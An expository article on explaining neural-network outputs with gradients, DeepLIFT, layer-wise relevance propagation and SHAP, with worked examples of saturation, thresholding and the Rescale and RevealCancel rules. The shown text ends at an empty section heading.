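# DeepLIFT and SHAP: explaining a neural network's output by comparison with a reference input

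## What a gradient measures and where it misleads

DeepLIFT and SHAP explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its share of the credit. If a neural network classifies a photograph as a camera, for example, each pixel gets a score. Both methods take the model's output on the actual input, subtract its output on a neutral input such as an all-black image (or its average output over a set of such inputs), and divide the difference among the features. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) computes such scores by working backwards through a network. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) defines what the scores should be, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's procedure to estimate SHAP's scores.

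DeepLIFT grew out of dissatisfaction with the gradient, an older and simpler tool. The gradient's flaws are easy to overstate, so this section starts with what it does well.

### The network and its gradient

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum z through a nonlinearity. The most common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes max(0, z), so positive sums stay unchanged and negative sums become zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score per class, and a softmax function usually turns those scores into probabilities.

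The gradient of an output gives, for each input feature, the rate at which the output changes for an infinitesimal change in that feature, with the other features held fixed. These rates are measured at the input itself. Software computes them in a backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. At a weighted sum, the pass multiplies the incoming signal by the weight. At a nonlinearity, it multiplies the signal by the slope at z, the nonlinearity's input in the forward pass. For a ReLU, that slope is 1 if z was positive and 0 if z was negative, so an inactive ReLU blocks the signal completely. If a feature reaches the output by several routes, their contributions add up. One backward pass gives the rates for every feature, so gradients take little computation even for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has about 150,000 input values.

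In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. They already noted that the gradient shrinks to zero wherever the probability is flat.

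For image networks, the standard form is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned from a linear model, where the weights directly show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels and drew the result as an image. A small change to a bright pixel would move the class score more than the same change to a dark one. The maps carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to build an object-finding system without training it on object locations, and it had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 localisation contest. The winner, which did train on locations, had a 29.9%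 error rate.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches saliency maps in these terms, and describes a high-gradient pixel as one the network is "looking at". This overstates what a derivative measures, which is how the score would respond to a change in the pixel. A pixel can have a large derivative even if it contributes little to the current score.

A common refinement is gradient×input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its input value. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that it substantially improves saliency maps, and interpreted it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were set to zero. This estimate is exact for a linear model. Unlike a saliency map, gradient×input keeps the sign, so evidence against a class appears as a negative value.

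### Attribution, reference and completeness

An attribution is a set of scores, one per input feature, for how much each feature contributed to one output of the model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a second input, which they call the baseline and the DeepLIFT papers call the reference. They argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence. A network has no built-in representation of an absent pixel, so the user has to supply one. The paper suggests a black image for object recognition. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, base the choice of reference on what the user wants to measure differences against.

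With a reference in place, one can ask that the books balance. If F is the network, x the input and x′ the reference, completeness requires

score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₙ = F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness is called "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT papers, "local accuracy" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, and "efficiency" in game theory. Most additive methods still aim to divide the difference F(x) − F(x′) among the features, according to a recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since a method could satisfy it by assigning the entire difference to the first feature. But a method that violates it badly misstates the features' combined effect on the output.

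A plain gradient has no reference, and its values aren't designed to sum to a change in the output. Gradient×input implicitly uses an all-zero reference, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, so completeness requires its scores to sum to F(x) − F(0). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so around any typical input it equals g·x + b, where g is the gradient and b is the combined effect of the biases in that region. The scores therefore sum to g·x, or F(x) − b. This equals F(x) − F(0) only when b = F(0), as it does when the network has no biases or when the input and the zero reference lie on the same linear piece. Otherwise the total can be too small or too large.

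### Saturation

Saturation is the state in which a feature has already had its full effect, so small changes to it no longer move the output. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a network of two inputs,

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂).

The output rises from 0 as the inputs grow and stops at 1 once they sum to 1.

| i₁ | i₂ | 1 − i₁ − i₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
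| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU is inactive and the gradient with respect to each input is zero. Gradient×input therefore assigns 0 to both inputs. Yet the output is 1, and it would be 0 if both inputs were zero, so the two inputs together account for all of it. In the formula above, b is 1 even though F(0) is 0, so the whole output is attributed to the constant.

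Removing features one at a time is also misleading. Setting either i₁ or i₂ to zero leaves y at 1, because the other input alone is enough, so a user who tested each input separately would conclude that neither mattered.

A small but nonzero gradient can also mislead. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient×input accounts for about 3% of the change. A ReLU can also carry information by switching off. In a toy network from the 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU's activation is 2 on the reference and 0 on the actual input. This lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.1, yet the gradient with respect to both inputs is zero.

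Toy networks show only that this failure is possible. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for it in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They scaled the brightness of thirty random ImageNet images from zero up to its normal value and recorded the score of the top class. The curve of score against brightness flattened for every image, and for most of them it did so by about 20% brightness. The raw class scores before the softmax and the activations in intermediate layers also flattened, so the softmax was not the cause. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve at full brightness equals the sum of the gradient×input scores, so if the curve is flat there, the scores sum to nearly zero, however confident the prediction.

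Sundararajan and colleagues also give an example of high gradients at pixels that seem irrelevant. GoogLeNet labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and they concluded that the pixels were irrelevant. They are probably right, but under saturation, deleting one of several redundant regions also leaves the score unchanged, as the two-input network shows. To explain why an accurate network saturates, they hypothesize that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well.

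Gradient×input can vanish in a sufficiently saturated network. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tests attribution methods on recurrent networks with weights set by hand, so the rule each network follows is known in advance. When the internal activations were almost fully saturated, gradient×input returned zero for every symbol of the test input.

Language models have a version of the same problem in their attention layers, where a softmax converts scores into weights on the words of the text. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each internal component of a model matters. *AtP* (2024) found in experiments that this method overlooked many influential components feeding a saturated attention softmax. Replacing the slope of the softmax with the actual difference in attention weight recovered many of them. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization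 via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient can also vanish when the words have similar effects on the output. Raising one attention score raises that word's weight and lowers all the others, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

### Thresholding

Gradient×input can also err in the other direction. Another example from Shrikumar and colleagues is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which outputs ReLU(x − 10).

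| x | Output | Gradient | Gradient×input | Left on the bias | Output minus output at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 | −10 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 | −10 | 2 |

As x passes 10, the output barely changes, but the score for x jumps from 0 to just over 10 because the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold. The bias contributes −10, so at x = 10.01 the contributions correctly add up to the output of 0.01. This is still a poor explanation, because a user who sees only the feature scores learns that x contributed 10.01 to an output of 0.01. A deep network contains many ReLUs, each with its own threshold, and a tiny change in the input can push one of them across its threshold and change the scores abruptly.

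The last column shows the change in output from the reference. This change has no such jump, and it is nonzero (1) in the saturated network. DeepLIFT deals with both failures by passing such differences, instead of slopes, backwards through the network.

### Two different questions

None of this makes the gradient wrong. It is the right answer to a particular question, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, have a good example for telling that question apart from the one DeepLIFT and SHAP address. A model predicts the capital C that two investments will produce in ten years:

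C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂.

Someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and C comes to $115,000. Where would the next dollar matter most? The gradient is (1.05, 10), so a further dollar in the second investment returns almost ten times as much as one in the first. That is correct, and it would be correct whatever the sums already invested. What produced the $115,000? Here the first investment contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000, and the ranking flips. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, evidently a slip, since its own total requires $10,000.)

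The first kind of answer is a sensitivity and the second a contribution; Ancona and colleagues call them local and global attributions. In this linear model, gradient×input gives the contributions exactly. In a nonlinear network, it multiplies a feature's whole value by a slope that may hold only near the input, which causes both failures. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) tests the plain gradient on a simulated regression. As the gradient's definition implies, features with a linear effect consistently received a score close to 1, their slope, even though their actual effects on the prediction varied from case to case.

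Attributions can also mislead people who use them to predict how a model will behave near an input, for example whether a higher credit score would raise or lower a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, methods that are complete and also treat additive models feature by feature can do no better than random guessing at this task in the worst case. SHAP is such a method. Models that behave very differently near the input can get the same scores, because the scores also depend on what the model does far away, near the reference. In the saturated network, for example, any complete attribution at (1, 1) gives the two inputs a total of 1, yet nudging either input has no effect on the output. The gradient, unlike these methods, is reliable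 for infinitesimal changes, but it can also fail for larger ones. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs instead.

### Where the methods came from

DeepLIFT first appeared in the 2016 preprint, from a Stanford University group working largely on genomics. The preprint's evidence was fairly thin. Shrikumar and colleagues showed some example images. They also trained a network to recognise simulated DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns, and plotted scores in which gradient×input missed one pattern and DeepLIFT found both. The fuller 2017 paper superseded the preprint and added a second way of handling nonlinearities. Meanwhile, Sundararajan and colleagues at Google had responded to saturation with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path from reference to input. They set out the formal case for the method in 2017.

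SHAP came out of the University of Washington the same year. Lundberg and Lee wanted to unify a growing collection of explanation methods, and showed that six of them, including DeepLIFT, have the same additive form. They considered DeepLIFT's rules for nonlinearities intuitive but "heuristically chosen", and proposed DeepSHAP to base such rules on Shapley values.

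## How DeepLIFT propagates differences from a reference

DeepLIFT takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The user supplies a reference input and picks an output to explain, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. Run the reference through the network and record the value of every unit, both before and after its nonlinearity.
2. Do the same with the actual input.
3. Subtract the reference values from the actual ones. For a unit x, the result is its difference from the reference, Δx.
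4. Give every weight and every nonlinearity a multiplier, a number that does the job of a derivative in the backward pass.
5. Start at the chosen output and combine the multipliers layer by layer, down to the input.
6. Multiply each feature's combined multiplier by that feature's own difference from the reference. The product is the feature's score.

The user doesn't have to choose reference values for hidden units, because the first forward pass computes them all. A negative score means that the feature lowered the output relative to its value on the reference. In the FAQ of the inventors' code repository, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the developers caution that a negative score does not make a feature unimportant. Unimportant features have scores near zero.

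### Multipliers and their chain rule

Let t be the output, and let x₁, …, xₙ be a layer of units that together determine t. DeepLIFT gives each unit a contribution C(xᵢ→t), the part of Δt that it attributes to Δxᵢ. Shrikumar and colleagues require these contributions to add up to Δt. This is completeness, but they impose it at every layer, not only at the input.

The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

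m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx.

Unlike a derivative, it covers the whole distance from the reference to the input.

To get from neighbouring layers to distant ones, DeepLIFT uses a chain rule. If x feeds the units y₁, y₂, … and these feed t, then

m(x→t) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→t).

This rule has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, but it is a definition rather than a theorem. Other ways of passing credit down would also satisfy completeness. Shrikumar and colleagues state in their 2016 preprint that they assume a unit inherits credit through each unit it feeds, in proportion to its share of that unit's difference from its reference.

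The definition does preserve completeness. Suppose the scores already balance at layer y, so that Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t)·Δyⱼ = Δt. Suppose also that the multipliers into each yⱼ balance locally, so that Σᵢ m(xᵢ→yⱼ)·Δxᵢ = Δyⱼ. Then at layer x

Σᵢ m(xᵢ→t)·Δxᵢ = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t) · Σᵢ m(xᵢ→yⱼ)·Δxᵢ = Σⱼ m(yⱼ→t)·Δyⱼ = Δt.

The backward pass starts at t with a multiplier of 1, which gives a total of Δt, and each further layer preserves that total. Adding a rule for a new kind of layer therefore only requires checking that the rule preserves the total across that layer. Scores at a hidden layer sum to Δt just as scores at the input do. For some vision tasks, kundajelab suggests stopping at a higher convolutional layer, where the results may be better than at the pixels.

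### The Linear rule and the Rescale rule

For a weighted sum y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the bias b is the same on the reference and on the input, so it drops out of the difference:

Δy = Σᵢ wᵢ·Δxᵢ.

The Linear rule sets the multiplier of xᵢ to its weight wᵢ, which is also the ordinary derivative. The same rule covers convolutional layers, which are also weighted sums. Biases cancel at every layer, so DeepLIFT never assigns credit to them.

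For a nonlinearity y = f(z) with a single input, completeness leaves no choice, because z has to receive all of Δy. The multiplier is

m(z→y) = Δy / Δz,

the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point on the curve of f. This is the Rescale rule. It also assumes that everything feeding into z, whether it pushes z up or down, shares this one slope. The RevealCancel rule, in the next section, drops that assumption because it can hide features that cancel each other.

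For a ReLU there are only four cases:

| z on the reference | z on the input | Rescale slope | Derivative at the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1 | −3 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the unit is on in both passes, or off in both, the Rescale slope equals the derivative. If the unit switches between the reference and the input, the slope differs from the derivative and lies strictly between 0 and 1.

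Dividing by Δz is numerically unstable when Δz is close to zero, so Shrikumar and colleagues instead use the derivative of f, which the ratio approaches as Δz shrinks. Captum, Meta's library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework, switches to the derivative by default when Δz is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. This can affect the final scores even when the nonlinearity's output has barely changed. Suppose one input raises z by 1 and another lowers it by 1, so that Δz and Δy are both zero. If the ReLU is on, its derivative of 1 gives the inputs scores of +1 and −1. A multiplier of 0 would give both a score of 0, which also satisfies completeness.

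Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, fits neither rule because it is a nonlinearity with many inputs. The 2017 paper leaves the problem open, and the usual stopgap was the ordinary gradient, which gives all the credit to the current maximum. This can break completeness. Suppose a pool receives (3, 0) on the reference and (0, 2) on the input, so its output falls from 3 to 2. The gradient credits the second unit with +2, although the output changed by −1. Captum instead credits a rise in the maximum to the unit that is largest on the input, and a fall to the unit that was largest on the reference. Here the first unit gets −1 and the second gets 0, which sum to the change in output. kundajelab reported that the violation had not been a salient problem for them in practice.

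### Three worked examples

The saturated network from the previous section, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), had a gradient of zero at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, DeepLIFT computes the following, reading the last column from the bottom up:

| Quantity | On (0, 0) | On (1, 1) | Difference | Multiplier to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
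| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the step from h to z, the derivative of the ReLU is 0 because z = −1, so using it would give both inputs a score of 0. The Rescale rule instead uses the slope Δh/Δz = (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, which gives each input a score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In the table, difference times multiplier equals 1 at z, h and y, and the two input scores also add up to 1, the whole change in the output.

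DeepLIFT splits the credit between inputs in proportion to each one's weight times its difference from the reference. At (2, 1), the ReLU's input falls by 3 but its output still falls by only 1, so the slope is 1/3 and the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. This split is a convention, since either input alone would have been enough to saturate the network. In the preprint's toy network, where a ReLU switches off and the output falls by 0.4, the same convention assigns a third of the change to the first feature and two thirds to the second, about −0.13 and −0.27.

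DeepLIFT makes the opposite correction for the threshold unit ReLU(x − 10), where gradient×input gives too large a score. With a reference of x = 0, the multiplier and the score are both 0 up to x = 10. At x = 10.01 the multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001, so the score is 0.01, compared with 10.01 for gradient×input. At x = 12 the multiplier is 2/12 and the score is 2. The score rises continuously from zero as x passes 10 and always equals the actual change in the output.

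Neither example has a feature that reaches the output by more than one route. For that, take two inputs and two hidden ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x₁ + x₂), y = 9h₁ − 3h₂ + 3.

On the reference (0, 0), the first ReLU is off, the second outputs 1, and y = 0. On the input (2, 1), the first outputs 2, the second is off, and y = 21. The sum inside h₁ rises by 3 and its output by 2, so the slope is 2/3. The sum inside h₂ falls by 3 and its output by 1, so the slope is 1/3. The multipliers for the two inputs are then

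x₁: 1 · 2/3 · 9 + (−2) · 1/3 · (−3) = 6 + 2 = 8

x₂: 1 · 2/3 · 9 + 1 · 1/3 · (−3) = 6 − 1 = 5.

Multiplying by the input differences, 2 and 1, gives scores of 16 and 5, which sum to 21. The hidden units' contributions also sum to 21, with h₁ contributing 9 × 2 = 18 and h₂ contributing (−3) × (−1) = 3. Gradient×input gives scores of 18 and 9, which sum to 27. It applies h₁'s full slope to the entire rise in that unit's input sum, although a third of the rise only brought the sum up to the threshold. It also misses h₂, because that unit is off at the input, even though switching it off raised the output by 3.

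### The same backward pass with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues showed how little separates DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule from an ordinary gradient. Consider a network built from weighted sums and single-input nonlinearities. The chain rule multiplies the weights and slopes along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the paths. DeepLIFT's multiplier is exactly the same sum, except that at each nonlinearity it replaces the derivative f′(z) with

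(f(z) − f(z₀)) / (z − z₀),

where z₀ is the nonlinearity's input on the reference. The proof takes a few lines. The two chain rules have the same form, and the Linear rule's multiplier is already the derivative, so the nonlinearities are the only place where the two calculations can differ. The last step differs as well, since DeepLIFT multiplies by the feature's difference from the reference and gradient×input multiplies by its value. With an all-zero reference, even that difference disappears.

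The replacement slope is the average of f′ over the interval from z₀ to z. For example, as a ReLU's input goes from −1 to 3, its derivative is 0 for the first quarter of the interval and 1 for the rest, so the average is 3/4, as in the earlier table. Averaging explains both repairs, because a unit that saturated between the reference and the input keeps a nonzero slope, and a unit that has only just crossed its threshold has a slope near zero.

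DeepLIFT takes these averages one nonlinearity at a time and then multiplies them. A product of averages generally differs from the average of the products, so the final multiplier may not equal the whole-network average that integrated gradients uses. Because DeepLIFT averages locally, its scores can also depend on how the network is written.

The result has made DeepLIFT much easier to implement. The original code has to rebuild a trained network from its own fairly short list of supported layer types. Ancona and colleagues instead keep the network as it is and override the derivative of each nonlinearity in the framework's existing backward pass. Captum does the same. It runs the input and the reference together in one batch, so that both values are available at each nonlinearity. During the backward pass it multiplies the incoming signal by Δy/Δz instead of f′(z), and at the end it multiplies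 the result by the input minus the reference. It can also report the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the output. A gap well beyond rounding error means that some operation in the network lacked a rule whose contributions add up to the change in that operation's output.

Captum stores a single pair of values for each nonlinear module, so a model that calls the same ReLU module twice can trigger an error. The developers ask users to define a separate module for each use. The *attribution algorithms* page of Captum's documentation lists only the Rescale rule as supported. kundajelab confirms that implementations of this kind match the original Rescale rule exactly for weighted sums, convolutions and single-input nonlinearities. Products of two activations, as in attention layers and the gates of recurrent networks, need their own rules, which a later section covers.

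### Layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT was not the first method to send something other than a gradient backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had already proposed to divide up a classifier's output among the pixels of an image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value itself, which it calls the relevance of the output unit. Each unit then hands its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its sum. If unit i has activation aᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ into unit j, the basic rule is

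relevance from j to i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × relevance of j,

where zⱼ is the whole sum, including the bias. The version known as epsilon-LRP adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator so that it can't come too close to zero.

Ancona and colleagues prove that epsilon-LRP, with ε small enough to ignore, also equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, although LRP doesn't look much like a gradient. The modified gradient's slope at each nonlinearity is f(z)/z, the slope of the line from the origin to the actual point. LRP has no explicit reference, whereas DeepLIFT draws its line from the reference point.

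On a ReLU network, the origin turns out to be an uninformative starting point. The ratio f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, exactly like the derivative, so epsilon-LRP gives the same scores as gradient×input. The 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues shows the same thing by direct cancellation. Along a path i→j→k through active ReLUs, where each activation equals its sum, the relevance of i is

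(aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · aₖ = aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ.

The intermediate activations cancel, leaving the input times the product of the weights, which is gradient×input. Epsilon-LRP therefore assigns zero to both inputs in the saturated network at (1, 1), and it has the same jump at a threshold.

Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. A zero input then produces zero at every hidden unit, so each reference point is the origin and the two lines coincide. Koenen and Wright (2023) state the result more loosely in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, writing that DeepLIFT with a zero reference coincides with both LRP and gradient×input whenever the activations cross the origin. The saturated network is a counterexample, since its ReLU crosses the origin but its biases make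 DeepLIFT give 0.5 where gradient×input gives 0. Even without biases, a tanh unit with an input of 2 gets a score of 0.96 from DeepLIFT and LRP but only 0.14 from gradient×input.

Comparing with a reference removes the jumps in DeepLIFT's scores that biases cause, but the scores can still jump in a ReLU network without biases, where all three methods agree. With a zero reference, the reference input to every ReLU is 0, where its slope changes, so the Rescale slope jumps from 0 to 1 just as the derivative does. For example, the scores for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) are 5 and −4.99 at (5, 4.99), but both are zero at (5, 5.01).

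Epsilon-LRP has more serious trouble with nonlinearities that are nonzero when their input is zero. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so the ratio f(z)/z that epsilon-LRP uses is about 50 at z = 0.01, although the sigmoid's true slope never exceeds 0.25. In experiments on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores with sigmoid units, and they suspected that these large ratios concentrate the relevance on a few features. DeepLIFT's slope is an average of true slopes, so for a sigmoid it never exceeds 0.25.

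These equivalences do not cover LRP's many rules other than epsilon. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested many methods that modify the backward pass, including LRP and DeepLIFT, and found that the explanations from every method except DeepLIFT were independent of the later layers' parameters. This result is damaging because a classifier selects one class over another in its later layers. It can't apply to epsilon-LRP on ReLU networks, though, because that method equals gradient×input and so uses the weights of every layer. Researchers are still developing LRP for newer architectures. For instance, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares two variants for the networks behind language models, and finds that treating attention weights as constants in the middle and later layers brings the scores closer to the effect of removing each input.

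### Which output to explain

For a classifier, the user can explain either the final probability or the logit, which is the value just before the sigmoid or softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit because completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in the output, and a probability can't change by more than 1, however strong the evidence. Features that push the probability in the same direction therefore have to share a limited total.

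Their example is a sigmoid output with logit x₁ + x₂ and a reference of (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5.

| Input | Probability | Scores for the probability | Scores for the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) | ≈ 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 50 and 0 |
| (100, 100) | ≈ 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 100 and 100 |

From the first row to the second, x₁ doubles. Its score for the logit doubles, as it should, but its score for the probability halves because x₂ now receives part of the same 0.5. Anyone comparing the probability scores across inputs would conclude that x₁ had become less important. The original code targets the logit by default for sigmoid and softmax outputs, and kundajelab advises using the last layer for regression models with a linear output.

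A softmax raises a further problem, because it responds only to the differences between logits. A feature that adds 4 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, but it would get a score of 4 for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the feature's mean score over all n classes:

normalised score for class c = score for class c − (1/n) × (sum of the scores for all classes).

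The feature that adds 4 to every logit now gets a score of 0. A feature that contributes 5, 1 and 0 to three logits gets 3, −1 and −2. After this step, the scores for a class sum to the change in its logit minus the average change over all the logits. This doesn't require a backward pass for every class. By the Linear rule, we can instead subtract from each weight into the softmax layer the mean of the weights from the same unit to all classes, which doesn't change the network's probabilities.

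This correction may do very little when there are many classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's 2022 study of explanations that contrast one class with others. Their image classifier distinguished 200 kinds of bird, and subtracting the mean over the other classes barely changed how the maps looked, because each of those classes has so little weight in the average. The average also mostly reflects species that were never plausible answers.

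The alternative in that study is to propagate the gradient from the probability instead of the logit. Up to a constant factor, this gives the gradient of the target's logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of the other logits. Each other class is weighted by its share of the probability not assigned to the target, so more probable classes have more influence. Eriksson and colleagues tested this on images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that a map marked as favouring the second class and blurred the rest, altering the same number of pixels for logit maps as for probability maps. On the original images, the second class had on average 0.288 of the two leading classes' combined probability. With maps from Grad-CAM, a method that weights a late layer's activations by their gradients, this share rose to 0.461 for logit maps and 0.759 for probability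 maps.

None of these maps came from DeepLIFT. Using DeepLIFT to explain the probability would bring back the shrinking scores in the table above. A user who wants to know why the network preferred one class to a close rival can instead explain the difference between their logits. That difference is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, so by the Linear rule each feature's score is its score for the first class minus its score for the second. Shrikumar and colleagues used this subtraction to choose which pixels to erase from a handwritten 8 to turn it into a 3 or a 6.

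## Treating positive and negative contributions separately: the RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule's single slope can mislead when one input pushes a nonlinearity's sum up and another pushes it down. The 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrates the problem with the minimum of two numbers, which a ReLU network can compute as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂).

If i₁ is larger than i₂, the ReLU outputs i₁ − i₂, and subtracting that from i₁ leaves i₂. If i₁ is smaller, the ReLU outputs 0, which leaves i₁. If neither input is ever negative, the minimum works like a logical "and", because it is above zero only if both inputs are.

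### All the credit to one input

Take the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Three methods divide this rise in the same way:

- **Gradient×input.** The sum inside the ReLU is 2, so the ReLU is on. The first input reaches the output directly with a slope of 1 and through the ReLU with a slope of −1, and the two cancel. The second input has a slope of (−1) × (−1) = 1. The scores are 0 and 1.
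- **Integrated gradients.** On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), i₁ is always three times i₂, so the ReLU is on all the way and the gradient stays at (0, 1). The average gradient therefore gives the same scores, 0 and 1.
- **The Rescale rule.** The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so the Rescale slope is 1, the same as the derivative. The scores are again 0 and 1.

These scores satisfy completeness, so checking their sum would not expose a problem. They also reasonably describe sensitivity, since a small change in i₁ has no effect at (3, 1). But they are misleading about what produced the output, because setting i₁ to 0 would lower it from 1 to 0, exactly as setting i₂ to 0 would. The scores are also unstable, since i₂ gets all the credit at (1.01, 1) but i₁ gets it all at (0.99, 1).

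### Averaging over two orders

The RevealCancel rule splits the change in a nonlinearity's input into two parts. Δz⁺ is the sum of all the terms that raise z, and Δz⁻ is the sum of all the terms that lower it. For a nonlinearity y = f(z) with reference point z₀, the rule gives the two parts these shares of Δy:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z₀ + Δz⁺) − f(z₀)] + ½ [f(z₀ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z₀ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(z₀ + Δz⁻) − f(z₀)] + ½ [f(z₀ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z₀ + Δz⁺)].

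Each formula averages two measurements of the same part's effect, one with that part added first and one with it added second. In the example, z₀ = 0, Δz⁺ = 3 and Δz⁻ = −1:

| Order | Effect of the positive part | Effect of the negative part |
|---|---|---|
| Positive part first | ReLU(3) − ReLU(0) = 3 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(3) = −1 |
| Negative part first | ReLU(2) − ReLU(−1) = 2 | ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0) = 0 |
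| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The two averages add up to 2, the total change in the ReLU's output. The negative part has no effect when it comes first, because the ReLU's output is already zero and can't go lower. The Rescale rule gives a split of 3 and −1, which matches only the first row.

Each part now has its own multiplier: 2.5/3 for the positive part and (−0.5)/(−1) = 0.5 for the negative part. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so the final scores are

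i₁: 3 − 2.5 = 0.5

i₂: −(−0.5) = 0.5.

In the 2019 slides *Understanding Genome Regulation with Interpretable Deep Learning*, Shrikumar works through the same network at (10, 6) and gets 3 for each input. For any non-negative inputs and a zero reference, each input receives half the minimum, so swapping i₁ and i₂ no longer flips the scores.

The rule can also be described in terms of the interaction between the two parts, meaning the change in output that neither part produces alone. Here the positive part alone raises the ReLU's output by 3 and the negative part alone does nothing, but together they raise it by only 2, so the interaction is −1. RevealCancel gives each part its effect alone plus half of the interaction, so the positive part gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the negative part gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting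 Attribution Methods*, rewrite fourteen attribution methods as ways of sharing out the terms of a polynomial approximation to the network. In their analysis too, the two DeepLIFT rules differ in how they share the interactions between positive and negative inputs.

If every input pushes z in the same direction, there is only one part, and RevealCancel gives the same result as Rescale. This is true of the saturated network and the threshold unit from the earlier sections, so their corrected scores stay the same.

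### More than two inputs

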